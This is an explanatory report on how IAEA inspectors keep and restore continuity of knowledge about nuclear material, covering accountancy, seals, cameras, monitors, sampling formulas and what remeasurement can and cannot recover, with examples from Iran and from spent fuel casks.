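# Continuity of knowledge in nuclear safeguards and what is lost when monitoring lapses

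## What is continuity of knowledge, and why do nuclear inspectors need it?

In nuclear inspection, continuity of knowledge means an unbroken, trustworthy record that an item, a stock or an activity has not changed unseen since inspectors last verified it. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states use nuclear material as they have agreed to. These checks are called safeguards. The term has been in the news mostly because of Iran, where the IAEA lost parts of its record from 2021 onwards and has not verified the country's uranium enriched to 60 percent since the military strikes of June 2025.

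Inspectors who weighed, sampled and sealed a steel cylinder of uranium a year ago may still rely on that measurement today, provided that it was right to begin with, that the cylinder is the same one, and that nobody has opened it. (Uranium decays too slowly to matter over a year, but accountants have to correct for decay in plutonium, one of whose isotopes has a half-life of about 14 years.) The seal is evidence that the cylinder is the same one and still closed, though it cannot make the original measurement more accurate. Jennifer Wagman explains in the IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) that an inspector can fix a seal no larger than a coin to a container and return years later to check whether anyone opened it. If the seal is broken, the measurement still stands as a record of last year's contents, but it is no longer good evidence of what the cylinder holds now.

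The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) has no entry for continuity of knowledge. The phrase appears in the definitions of other terms, chiefly containment and surveillance. Containment means the structural features of a building, container or piece of equipment that preserve continuity of knowledge by preventing undetected access to items or undetected movement of them. A wall or seal cannot stop a government that owns the storeroom from entering, but it can make entry leave a trace. Surveillance means collecting information, through inspectors' observations or recording devices, about the material, its containment, the IAEA's equipment and activities at the site.

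Continuity of knowledge can also cover a process, such as the total a plant produced in March, as well as an object, such as a cylinder that has stayed closed. In what the IAEA calls continuous inspection, inspectors maintain continuity of knowledge of both the inventory and the flow of material by witnessing key operations and recording operating data. A seal is enough for the cylinder, but a person or an instrument has to record the plant's process while it runs.

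The IAEA has far too few inspectors to measure everything again on each visit or to stay at every site permanently. According to the IAEA Bulletin, about 280 inspectors spent a total of about 14,600 days in the field in 2021, and the IAEA had more than 1,300 facilities and other locations to cover. That is roughly eleven inspector-days per location. Inspectors usually travel in teams of two to ten, so the average location has inspectors present on even fewer days. Inspection time differs greatly between a big enrichment plant and a small laboratory, but at most locations the IAEA depends for most of the year on the devices it left behind. These include seals, of which inspectors verified about 27,900 that year.

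### Accountancy comes first

Nuclear material accountancy means measuring and recording how much material is present, how much arrives and how much leaves. Most seals and cameras, which are used for containment and surveillance, take no measurements. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model text for most safeguards agreements, describes accountancy as the measure "of fundamental importance" and containment and surveillance as "important complementary measures".

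The bookkeeping resembles that of a warehouse. The plant operator divides the site into areas small enough that staff can determine every transfer in and out, keeps a running ledger for each area, and from time to time takes a physical inventory, which means establishing by count and measurement what is really there. The state reports the results, and the IAEA checks them against the plant's records and against its own measurements. Underneath lies one equation:

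closing stock = opening stock + additions − removals

Inspectors compare the book inventory, the amount of material that should be present, with the physical inventory at the end of the period (PE). In the IAEA's notation, the book inventory is PB + X − Y, where PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the sum of the increases and Y is the sum of the decreases. A store that opens the year with 400 kg of uranium, receives 150 kg and ships 90 kg has a book inventory of 460 kg. If the closing measurement gives 458 kg, the 2 kg difference is "material unaccounted for", which may be only measurement error.

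Containment and surveillance protect this sum when no inspector is present, and sometimes during the count itself. The concealment methods in the IAEA's glossary include replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies and borrowing material. A state that has removed material from one plant brings in similar material from another for the inspection, then sends it back, so that the IAEA counts the same drums twice. Inspectors can count drums carefully and still miss this, but a seal on each drum after its first count, or a camera on the loading door, makes borrowing much harder. Inspectors also use seals to "freeze" material that they have not yet had time to measure.

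A broken seal or a dead camera does not show that any material is missing. The IAEA relies on verifying the material itself to finally resolve such anomalies. In practice, accountancy comes first in the sense that when the record between two measurements fails, inspectors measure the material again, if it is still there and they can get to it.

### Stocks, flows, items and bulk

The opening and closing terms of the equation are stocks, amounts that exist at one moment. Additions and removals are flows, amounts made, used or moved over a period. In an enrichment plant, centrifuges spin uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that becomes a gas when warmed, to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction most readily. The uranium in the plant's storeroom on 31 December is a stock, and the uranium enriched during December is a flow. If inspectors doubt their first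 measurement of the storeroom's contents, they can usually weigh them again in January. But they cannot go back and observe December's enrichment, so they depend on records made at the time or any traces the work left.

Accountants also separate items from bulk material, and continuity of knowledge works differently for each. Items are units that an inspector can identify individually, such as fuel assemblies or numbered drums. Bulk material is gas, liquid, powder, or pellets too numerous to label. At a facility that handles only items, such as most reactors, inspectors count the items, read their identification numbers and check that each one is intact. The difference between book and physical inventory there should be zero, and any other result means a mistake or missing material. At a plant that handles bulk material, the IAEA expects some difference, because no measurement of bulk material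 is exact and some of the material sticks to pipes and filters.

UF6 is bulk material while it is inside the centrifuges and their piping. It becomes an item once the operator has drawn it off into a numbered cylinder. After inspectors have measured and sealed the cylinder, they can count it instead of weighing it again for as long as the seal holds. Much of the labour that continuity of knowledge saves is this kind of repeated measurement.

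### How much matters, and how soon

Inspectors cannot track every gram, so the IAEA sets inspection goals using a threshold called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device "cannot be excluded". For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235 (natural uranium has about 0.7 percent), it is 25 kg of contained uranium-235. At 60 percent enrichment, that much uranium-235 is contained in about 42 kg of uranium, or roughly 62 kg of UF6. The IAEA warns against confusing a significant quantity with a critical mass, the amount that sustains a chain reaction. The significant quantity includes an allowance for material lost in processing.

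Inspectors also consider how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into finished metal components for a weapon. The IAEA estimates this conversion time for each kind of material.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, already metal | 7–10 days |
| Unirradiated compounds of these, mixtures containing them, and scrap | 1–3 weeks |
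| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 and uranium-233; thorium | 3–12 months |

Highly enriched UF6 belongs in the second row, and the IAEA puts pure compounds towards the short end of that range. "Unirradiated" material has not been through a reactor, so it lacks the intensely radioactive fission products that make spent fuel slow and dangerous to process.

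The IAEA bases its inspection intervals on these estimates. The customary interval for unirradiated highly enriched uranium is one month, against three months for the same material in irradiated fuel and a year for low enriched uranium. A month is of the same order as the conversion time but no shorter, so on the table's figures, a state that took UF6 the day after a visit could have metal components before the next one. The estimates are pessimistic, though, because they assume that the state has already built the necessary workshops, rehearsed with substitute materials, and made and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They also leave out the time for moving the material and final assembly. The monthly interval looks like a compromise between that worst case and the cost of more frequent visits.

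As long as the monitoring record is unbroken, inspectors do not have to remeasure everything at each monthly check. They can examine seals, review camera footage, and count and measure selectively, leaving the full inventory for the yearly exercise. Without the record, they would have to establish again at each visit how much material is present.

### What inspectors have a right to see

How complete a record the IAEA can keep depends on what a state has agreed to. The basic agreement is the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which states without nuclear weapons conclude under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the IAEA's model text, it covers all nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" on the state's territory or under its control, but routine inspections give inspectors access only to strategic points agreed in advance and to accounting and operating records. Inspectors can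 ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but going beyond the usual access requires consultation and the state's consent. Mining and ore processing fall outside the ordinary safeguards procedures, and routine inspectors do not visit workshops that make centrifuges but hold no uranium.

The Additional Protocol, a further agreement that a state may conclude, fills part of this gap. Under it, the state also declares its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research, the buildings on its nuclear sites and its manufacture of certain nuclear-related equipment. Inspectors gain "complementary access", normally at 24 hours' notice but sometimes at two hours' or less on a site they are already visiting, and they may swipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. This access is still not continuous monitoring. The IAEA may not check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and it uses access selectively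 to look for undeclared material or to settle a particular question.

The JCPOA, the nuclear deal that Iran reached in 2015 with six powers and the European Union, extended monitoring further, but only in Iran. Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally and let the IAEA monitor the production of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, the centrifuges in storage, and the output of uranium ore concentrate, all of which its safeguards agreement leaves largely unmonitored. It also gave inspectors daily access to the enrichment plant at Natanz on request. Much of what the deal added was a record of flows, including flows of equipment that is not nuclear material. A state can end this kind of monitoring, which breaks the record of those flows, and still let inspectors maintain their record of its declared uranium.

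### Diversion found, not found, or impossible to tell

Inspectors keep the record so that they can judge whether a state has diverted nuclear material, though public debate often conflates three different judgements. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA defines diversion as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, "or for purposes unknown". Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argues that the obligation not to divert must also cover material a state never declared, because otherwise a state could escape the ban by not declaring it.

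A finding of diversion needs positive evidence. Carlson thinks inspectors are unlikely ever to find an actual weapon, and he reads the phrase "purposes unknown" as sparing the IAEA a standard of proof that it could not meet in practice. But in his view, the IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that rules on such cases, cannot infer diversion merely because nobody knows the purpose. The evidence has to make diversion more likely than not, and the Board has to take a reasonable explanation from the state seriously.

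A finding of no diversion is only as reliable as the checks behind it. If inspectors' checks would catch a given diversion nine times in ten and seldom raise a false alarm, a clean result cuts the odds that it happened to about a tenth of what they were before. If no checks were running, finding nothing doesn't change the odds. The IAEA therefore offers "credible" rather than absolute assurance. It reserves its strongest conclusion, that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities, for states that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force.

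If no later evidence fills a gap in the record, inspectors can only say that they cannot tell whether nuclear material was diverted. This does not accuse the state of anything. The IAEA lists the inability to attain a safeguards objective as a possible anomaly "regardless of the reason", which would cover a fire that destroyed the cameras as well as a state that turned inspectors away. But it can still have consequences for the state. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the Board may report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no diversion took place. The Board must first weigh how much assurance the safeguards did provide and give the state every reasonable opportunity to supply what is missing. Carlson, drawing on a history of the negotiations written by American participants, concludes that the drafters wanted the Board to be able to act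 even when it could not reach a definitive finding of non-compliance.

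## How do seals, cameras and automatic monitors keep the record?

An enrichment plant might keep twenty steel cylinders of enriched UF6 in a storeroom. On their first visit, inspectors check the number on each cylinder against the plant's list and weigh the cylinders. They measure the enrichment of some with a gamma-ray detector held against the steel, and take small samples from others for analysis. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a yearly report to member states, describes a method for measuring the enrichment of UF6 samples at the plant, which avoids the delay of shipping them to a laboratory. Avoiding that delay matters most if the uranium could be highly enriched.

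By the end of the visit, the IAEA has a baseline of twenty identified cylinders with known contents. Seals on the cylinders and a camera in the room protect that baseline until the next visit. In other places, instruments take measurements automatically. By mid-2025, the IAEA's register listed about 55,600 items of safeguards equipment, including laboratory and computer equipment. Together they had cost more than €259 million.

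### Seals

An inspector threads a wire through the cover over a cylinder's valve and closes the wire's two ends inside a seal, so that nobody can reach the valve without disturbing the wire.

Passive seals have no electronics. Since the 1960s, the IAEA's standard model has been a copper cap that snaps onto a metal base over the ends of the wire. Both parts carry unique markings on their inner surfaces. At the next visit, the inspector checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the whole seal back to Vienna. Staff there look for signs that the seal was opened and check the markings to make sure it isn't a copy. The method is reliable but slow, because nobody fully examines the old seal until after the inspector has attached a new one and left.

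The IAEA is gradually replacing this model with one of aluminium and polycarbonate that inspectors can check on the spot. According to the IAEA Bulletin, the inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching the seal, using a reader with its own lens and lighting. On a later visit, the inspector photographs the seal again with the same kind of reader and compares the pictures. The etched pattern shows whether it is the original seal, and damage shows whether anyone has tampered with it.

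A passive seal can show that somebody opened a cylinder, but not when. If an inspector checks the seal in June and finds its wire broken in December, the cylinder's contents are in doubt for the whole six months. An active seal has a battery-powered circuit that continuously monitors a loop, often an optical fibre, and logs the time whenever someone opens or closes it. If the log shows one opening, on 3 October, the June measurement is still good evidence of what the cylinder held on 2 October. Active seals are reusable, and the IAEA can read some of them remotely. They cost more and depend on batteries, which may be why most seals are still passive. Inspectors verified roughly 27,900 seals in 2021, of which over 17,000 were passive.

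The IAEA treats the container, the means of attaching the seal, and the seal itself as one sealing system, and inspectors must examine all three before they can conclude that the system worked. An intact seal proves little if the cylinder has a hole in its side or the valve cover has come loose from its hinge. A spent fuel cask can weigh more than a hundred tonnes, which makes it hard to lift at each visit to examine the bottom. Inspectors can instead run a seal between the cask and something immovable. If that seal is intact, the cask has not moved, and they do not need to check its underside.

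In halls that hold many casks, the IAEA has begun to monitor the space around the casks instead of sealing each one. A laser system detects anything that enters a defined area, and by the end of 2024 the IAEA had installed it at five facilities in four states.

### Cameras

The seals in the storeroom protect the contents of each cylinder, but they do not stop anyone from wheeling a sealed cylinder out the door. An inspector would not learn of the removal until the next count, so technicians mount a camera with a view of the cylinders and the exit.

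Safeguards cameras mostly take still pictures at set intervals. Technicians choose the interval based on how long it would take to move an item. If removing a cylinder takes at least forty minutes, a picture every five minutes should capture any removal several times. That interval gives 288 pictures a day, or about 26,000 in three months. The camera stores them in its own memory and has a battery in case mains power fails.

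A camera's memory and battery limit how long the IAEA can go between visits. If the memory holds three months of pictures, somebody has to collect them and clear space within three months, or the camera will stop recording or overwrite its oldest pictures. During servicing, technicians also replace worn batteries, check that the camera still has the right view, and examine the seal on its housing, which, like the seals on cylinders, shows whether anyone has opened it.

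A reviewer then compares the pictures with what the operator declared. If the plant's log records a cylinder leaving at ten o'clock on 12 May, the pictures should show one leaving then, and no others. Nearly all of the 26,000 pictures will show an empty room, so reviewers use software to pick out the ones where something has changed. The IAEA has also authorised image analysis by deep learning at seven facilities in Canada. It reports that this saves inspectors substantial time, but the time saved doesn't show how many movements the software misses.

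A camera can show that twenty cylinders stood in a room all year, but inspectors still depend on the original measurement and the seals to establish what was inside them. The camera also records what enters and leaves the room. The seals on the twenty cylinders would not reveal an undeclared one that was brought in and removed two days later.

### Instruments that measure

Centrifuges in an enrichment plant run day and night, and inspectors need a record of how much uranium passed through and how far the plant enriched it. The IAEA uses unattended monitoring systems to collect this information. In these systems, detectors or other sensors connected to a computer in a tamper-evident cabinet take measurements continuously with no inspector present.

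Some automatic monitors simply count what passes them. Certain power reactors take on fresh fuel while running, so inspectors have no refuelling shutdown in which to count the fuel in the core. Radiation detectors near the core and on the route to the storage pond register each bundle of used fuel as it comes out. Detectors at a doorway can also register material passing through.

Other systems measure a process from which inspectors can calculate what they want to know. At some research reactors, instruments record the flow and temperature of the cooling water, from which the reactor's power follows:

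power = mass of water per second × heat capacity of water × rise in temperature

If 100 kg of water passes through a reactor each second and leaves 6 °C warmer than it entered, the reactor is producing about 2.5 megawatts of heat. The reactor's power over time limits how many neutrons it can have produced, and so how much plutonium anyone could have made by placing uranium in or near the core. If an operator declared a year at low power but ran the reactor at high power, the water would have carried away more heat than the declared power could produce.

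The on-line enrichment monitor, which the IAEA put into use at Iran's Natanz plant in 2016 under the JCPOA, measures the enrichment of uranium gas in a pipe continuously, whereas samples show it only at the moments they are taken. A detector on the outside of the pipe measures gamma rays of an energy characteristic of uranium-235. Pressure and temperature sensors are used to calculate the density of the gas, and therefore the total amount of uranium in front of the detector. Dividing the gamma signal by this amount gives the enrichment, after a correction for uranium stuck to the pipe wall. If the gamma signal doubles while pressure and temperature stay the same, the enrichment has roughly doubled.

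But this monitor does not measure how much the plant has produced, because gas at a given pressure may be moving through the pipe quickly or slowly. To find the quantity, inspectors need the cylinders to be weighed, either as they fill or once they are full. The IAEA reports that the United States has handed over an unattended system that determines both the enrichment and the mass of uranium-235 in cylinders at centrifuge plants. It covers the uranium going in, the enriched product and the depleted remainder. With all three, inspectors can check the plant's material balance against figures that did not come from the operator.

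### Remote transmission and authentication

If the state agrees, devices can send their data to the IAEA's headquarters or a regional office. Inspectors then no longer have to travel to collect the data, and they can plan visits around what it shows.

The devices also send regular reports on their own condition, which the IAEA calls state of health data. These cover malfunctions, signs of tampering and anything else that limits the equipment's ability to work as planned. Suppose the storeroom camera fails the day after servicing and the next service is three months away. Without the reports, the IAEA would discover a gap of nearly three months at that next service. With a daily report, it would know of the failure within a day or so, and the gap would last only until a technician could get to the site. The IAEA also has reason to investigate if the reports stop. A broken connection need not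 damage the record, because the devices keep a backup copy on site.

Remote data become more important when inspectors cannot travel. According to the IAEA, remote data collection, unattended monitors, and containment and surveillance were vital to maintaining continuity of knowledge at facilities that inspectors had trouble reaching, particularly in Ukraine. The seals and monitors had to be in place already because they cannot be installed remotely.

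All this equipment stands in the inspected party's buildings, and the data often travel over that party's cables. The IAEA therefore needs to authenticate the data, which means confirming that they came from a particular device and that nobody has changed them since. A digital signature makes this possible. The device uses a secret key to calculate a code from each picture or reading. If anyone later alters the picture, even by one pixel, the code no longer matches. The most useful signature systems use one key to sign and a different key to check, so the IAEA can let the state or the operator check the data too without enabling them to produce forgeries. This helps when the IAEA shares equipment with them, as it often does to save money. Encryption, unlike a signature, prevents outsiders from reading the data.

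A valid signature proves where a picture came from, but not that it shows anything useful. The protection also depends on the hardware that holds the key. If somebody compromises a component critical to a device's security, the IAEA can no longer authenticate the device's data or use it to draw independent conclusions. A camera could therefore take a clear picture every five minutes for a year and still leave a gap in the record. The IAEA has its own staff or outside experts look for weaknesses in each type of equipment before it authorises inspectors to use it.

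### Two devices where measuring again is hard

For the cylinders in the storeroom, one seal each and a shared camera may well be enough, because inspectors can reweigh a cylinder if its seal fails. Spent fuel in a closed cask is harder to check again. It is intensely radioactive, and reopening the cask takes special equipment, weeks of preparation and the operator's cooperation. When material is difficult to verify, the IAEA normally applies dual containment and surveillance, in which two devices cover the same material so that the agency can rely on one if the other fails. The IAEA approved such a system for a dry storage facility in Brazil in the year to June 2025.

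How much a second device helps depends on whether it can fail for the same reasons as the first. Suppose that each device has a 1 in 100 chance of losing its record in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both records is 1 in 10,000. But if both rely on a power supply that has a 1 in 200 chance each year of failing for long enough to stop them, the chance of losing both is at least 1 in 200, so the second device at best halves the risk. Two identical cameras on one wall can fail for the same reason, but a camera and a passive seal share few causes of failure other than events such as a fire, or a decision by the state to remove both.

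The IAEA can also check the record before the material becomes hard to reach. It is developing software that matches the operator's declarations with data from IAEA instruments almost as events happen. Before the operator welds a canister of spent fuel shut, for example, the system can confirm that the necessary data exist and agree with the declaration. If something is missing, inspectors can still measure the fuel. The IAEA has built a first prototype for the plant in Finland where the operator will pack spent fuel for burial.

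### How a record ends

Most breaks have dull causes, and they differ in how much they leave behind.

| What happens | What the IAEA still has |
|---|---|
| The power fails and the battery runs down | Pictures up to the last one saved, so inspectors know when the gap began |
| Nobody services the camera and its memory fills up | Pictures for only as long as the memory lasts |
| A crate or scaffolding blocks the view | Genuine pictures that do not show the cylinders |
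| Somebody breaks a passive seal | The result of the last check, but no date for the break |
| Somebody opens an active seal | A log of when the seal opened and closed |
| Fire, an attack or dismantling destroys a device | Whatever the IAEA had already received or collected |
| The state keeps the data | Nothing for now, but perhaps a full record later |

Withheld data are unlike the other cases because the record may still exist. If the state eventually hands over the memory cards and the signatures are valid, inspectors can review the pictures and close the gap, months or years late. If the state has erased the cards, the gap is permanent. While the data are withheld, the IAEA does not know whether the record survives, and it cannot tell whether a camera stopped working months ago.

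The IAEA has faced several of these problems at once in Iran. An attack on a workshop at Karaj in 2021 destroyed a camera, and in 2022 Iran had monitoring equipment removed. Egypt Independent's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026), a CNN investigation, describes disabling cameras as one of Iran's efforts to sabotage inspections.

Technical failure, by contrast, seems to be rare. For the year to June 2025, the IAEA puts the availability of its digital cameras, measuring instruments, unattended monitors and electronic seals at more than 99.9 percent, which it credits to spare capacity in the systems and preventive maintenance. It calculates availability as one minus the number of system failures divided by the number of times it used the systems, so the figure means fewer than one failure per thousand uses. It does not measure the share of the year in which the equipment worked, because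 a failure that lasts an hour counts the same as one that lasts two months. The formula also does not appear to count blocked views or footage that a state refuses to release, and it does not measure how often the equipment would detect tampering.

In 2025, the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). For 2023, the IAEA reported 1,376 cameras and 26,000 verified seals. The seal totals count checks during the year rather than seals in place, so their fall since 2021 does not necessarily mean that less material is under seal.

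### What inspectors do with an inconclusive result

Suppose the storeroom camera loses power in the seventh month, its battery runs down, and it records nothing for nine days. Inspectors arrive, count twenty cylinders, read their numbers and find all the seals intact. The gap hardly matters for the twenty cylinders, since the count shows that they are present and the intact seals are evidence that nobody opened them. But inspectors still cannot rule out that a cylinder left the room and came back, or that other material passed through. To check, they would look at the plant's records and any instruments elsewhere on the site.

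Suppose one of the twenty seals has a broken wire, and the operator says a forklift caught it in March. The IAEA expects accidents of this sort. If someone compromises a seal or camera, or may have to in an emergency, the state or operator should normally tell the IAEA by the fastest means available. Inspectors check whether that notice arrived in March and look up the pictures from that day. A prompt notice and a picture of the forklift make the explanation much more believable, but they do not establish what is in the cylinder.

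So the inspectors weigh that cylinder again and check its enrichment. If the results agree with the original ones within measurement error, they attach a new seal, and the cylinder has a new baseline. They can then report that all twenty cylinders are accounted for, nineteen by their seals and one by measurement. If they don't have time to measure the cylinder during the visit, they can put a new seal on it until they return. If the operator has already fed its contents back into the centrifuges, the inspectors can't measure them and have to check the plant's records instead.

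## When can a new measurement make up for a broken record?

A new measurement can replace a broken record if the material is still there, inspectors can get to it, and they know how much there should be. The cylinder whose seal wire was caught by a forklift met all three conditions, so inspectors needed only a scale and a gamma detector. The IAEA's rule that verifying the material settles any doubt about a seal or a camera works well in such cases.

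A larger failure takes more work to repair. A hypothetical storeroom holds forty equal cylinders containing a total of 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, an amount close in scale to Iran's unverified stock. The building floods, staff cut every seal to get the cylinders out, and a power failure stops the camera. Nobody has done anything wrong, but the IAEA has no trustworthy record of any cylinder for two weeks.

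### Re-verifying a storeroom

Re-verification means measuring or counting something again because the record since inspectors last verified it is broken or in doubt. Inspectors first put temporary seals on the cylinders to stop any further movement. Otherwise, the operator could move uranium from a cylinder the inspectors have just weighed into one they are about to weigh.

The operator then gives inspectors a list of each cylinder's number, location, weight and enrichment. Inspectors check recent receipts and shipments against documents such as weighing slips and shipping papers, then compare the list's total with the book inventory, the amount that should be in the room.

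Next, the inspectors repeat the counting, weighing and enrichment measurements of their first visit, subtracting the weight of the empty cylinder from the scale reading. Laboratory analysis of a few samples is slower than a gamma reading but much more exact. For each cylinder measured, they check whether measurement error could explain the difference between their result and the operator's figure.

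Inspectors need both the weight and the enrichment. If an operator removes a tenth of the contents of a cylinder enriched to 60 percent, the weight falls but the enrichment doesn't change. If the operator then replaces the missing tenth with natural uranium, the weight is right again, but the enrichment falls to about 54 percent.

The IAEA classifies shortfalls by size. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing. In a partial defect, some fraction of it is still there, and in a bias defect only a small fraction is gone. A quick gamma reading would expose a cylinder filled with sand, but detecting a 1 percent shortfall might require careful weighing and laboratory analysis. Inspectors therefore use quick methods on many cylinders and the most precise methods on a few.

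If everything agrees, inspectors reseal the cylinders, and the two-week gap in monitoring no longer matters for the uranium inside, because it is all there.

### How many cylinders to check

A large store can hold far more items than inspectors have time to measure, so they usually check a random sample. The IAEA calculates the size of the sample with this formula, rounding the result up to a whole number:

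n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here n is the number of containers to check and N is the number on the list. β is the risk inspectors accept of missing a diversion, so a β of 0.1 means a 90 percent chance of catching it. D is the smallest number of containers a state could empty to obtain a given amount, usually one significant quantity. To find D, inspectors divide that amount by the average content of a container and round up.

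If inspectors check a random fraction n/N of the containers, each emptied container has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping the check. The chance that all D of them escape is about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

Each cylinder in the flooded store holds 11 kg of uranium, including 6.6 kg of uranium-235. A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. Three cylinders contain only 19.8 kg, so a state would have to empty at least four to obtain that much, and D is 4. A 90 percent chance of detection allows a 0.1 chance of missing the diversion. The fourth root of 0.1 is about 0.562, and 40 × (1 − 0.562) is about 17.5, so inspectors have to check 18 of the 40 cylinders.

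| Chance of catching the removal of 25 kg | Cylinders to check, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 20 percent (the IAEA's "low" level) | 3 |
| 50 percent ("medium") | 7 |
| 90 percent ("high") | 18 |
| Certainty | 37 |

Inspectors would have to measure 37 cylinders to be certain of finding one that is not full, because 36 would still be full and a random sample of 36 could consist of only those. Raising the probability of detection from 90 percent to certainty roughly doubles the work, which is probably why the IAEA's usual detection levels go no higher than 90 percent.

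The formula is an approximation that tends to overestimate how many items need checking. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, an exact calculation lowers this number by at most three in all cases relevant to safeguards. In the flooded store, it lowers the number by one, since checking 17 cylinders already gives a chance of slightly over 90 percent.

Two of the formula's assumptions matter more. One is that all the containers hold the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when they do not, and models an operator who empties as few containers as possible and would therefore choose the fullest. If three of the forty cylinders held 9 kg of uranium-235 each, emptying those three would be enough, and inspectors who sampled 18 cylinders would detect it about 84 percent of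 the time, compared with 92 percent if the state had to empty four. Inspectors can reduce this problem by grouping unusually full cylinders separately and checking more of them.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every falsified cylinder they measure. If their instrument recognised only half of them, measuring the same 18 cylinders would give a detection chance of about 64 percent. An operator could try to exploit this by taking a little from many cylinders. To collect 25 kg by removing a tenth from each, the operator would have to tamper with 38 of the 40, so any sample of three would include at least one of them. But the inspectors' instruments would have to detect a 10 percent shortfall. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, explain that the agency calculates the probability of detection across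 the range from a few containers with large shortfalls to many with small ones.

A clean sample is evidence only about losses of the size that inspectors planned to detect. If the state had emptied just one cylinder, a sample of 18 would miss it more often than not. If any cylinder in the sample fails, inspectors need a further sampling plan to find out how much is missing, though with only forty cylinders they might as well measure them all.

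Even if inspectors measured all forty cylinders and found every declared gram, they would not know whether the operator's list was complete. N, the number of cylinders, comes from that list, so a forty-first cylinder filled during the two weeks and hidden in another building could not be in the sample. Inspectors need other kinds of evidence to find unrecorded production.

### When measurement error can hide a loss

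Inspectors can sample cylinders because each one is a separate item. For the bulk material in a plant's tanks, pipes and furnaces, they depend on the material balance of the whole plant. The remainder in that balance is called the material unaccounted for, and whether it is worrying depends on how large the measurement errors normally are.

Accountants combine the uncertainties of every weighing, volume reading and analysis into a standard deviation for the whole balance, written σ. If nothing is missing and the errors follow a bell curve, the remainder will be within 2σ of zero about 95 percent of the time. The IAEA treats a remainder as statistically significant if it is further from zero than a chosen limit, typically 2σ or 3σ. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but misses more real losses.

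The IAEA's reference values for this uncertainty date from the 1970s and reflect operating experience at each type of plant.

| Type of plant or store | Expected uncertainty of the balance (one σ) |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2 percent |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3 percent |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5 percent |
| Reprocessing, plutonium | 1 percent |
| Separate scrap store | 4 percent |
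| Separate waste store | 25 percent |

A σ of 1 percent of throughput is a respectable result for plutonium dissolved in acid along with highly radioactive waste. But σ grows with the size of the plant, while the significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg everywhere. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, σ would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the IAEA set its alarm to give a false alarm in one year out of a hundred, removing 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 1 percent to about 1.3 percent. For a 90 percent chance of an alarm, nearly 290 kg would have to be missing. At a small plant with a throughput of 200 kg a year, σ would be only 2 kg, and the same test would detect a loss of 8 kg about 95 percent of the time.

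Repeating a measurement averages out random errors, but it doesn't correct a scale that always reads 0.1 percent too high. Operators can also close the balance more often than once a year. An abrupt loss is then easier to detect because it is compared with the much smaller throughput of a week or a month. An operator could respond by taking a few hundred grams at a time, so the IAEA also adds up the remainders over several periods and looks for a trend.

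An operator who takes 8 kg from the large plant does not have to falsify records, because the loss becomes part of the declared remainder. If the remainder looks suspiciously large, the operator can shrink it by overstating something that left the plant, such as the plutonium in drums of waste. Inspectors can expose this by measuring the drums, but waste is hard to measure accurately, as the 25 percent in the table suggests.

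A break in the record makes this kind of deception easier. Inspectors can measure what is in the tanks afterward, but they may have only the operator's word for what came in and went out during the gap. The books could then balance simply because somebody adjusted them to match the remaining stock. So a new measurement makes up for less of the lost record at a bulk plant than in a storeroom, even when inspectors can reach every tank.

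### Spent fuel in sealed casks

Spent fuel assemblies are countable items, but they are hard to reach. Operators often move them to dry storage casks after some years in a cooling pool. A typical cask for pressurised-water reactor fuel holds 20 to 30 assemblies in a central basket surrounded by heavy shielding, according to *Cosmic Ray Muon Radiography Applications in Safeguards and Arms Control* (2018). Inspectors maintain the record of the contents with seals on the lid. Two assemblies contain roughly one significant quantity of plutonium, so if the seals fail, inspectors need a method that can detect two missing assemblies among two dozen.

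Opening the cask would answer the question. But *Methodologies for imaging a used nuclear fuel dry storage cask* (2018) describes opening and resealing one as prohibitively expensive, and *Nu Tools* (2021), a report on possible uses of neutrino detectors, cites the high risk and the resources required.

Measuring radiation from outside is safer but does not work well, because the shielding absorbs most of the radiation and the outer assemblies absorb much of what comes from the inner ones. *Nu Tools* explains that neutron and gamma measurements therefore have little or no sensitivity to a loss from the centre of the cask. An operator can also hide a removal from a neutron count, because fuel that has spent longer in a reactor gives off more neutrons. *Verifying Spent Fuel Containers Before Deep Geological Storage with Cosmic Ray Muons* (2019) notes that a few such assemblies can make up for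 the neutrons lost when others are removed.

Inspectors could record a cask's radiation pattern when the operator loads it and compare it with a later measurement. This "fingerprint" would need corrections for radioactive decay and for background radiation, which differs between the reactor site and the storage site. A more basic problem, according to *Verification of spent nuclear fuel in sealed dry storage casks* (2017), is that the method needs an earlier measurement and information from the operator about how heavily the reactor used the fuel. It therefore cannot help with a cask that nobody measured before the record broke.

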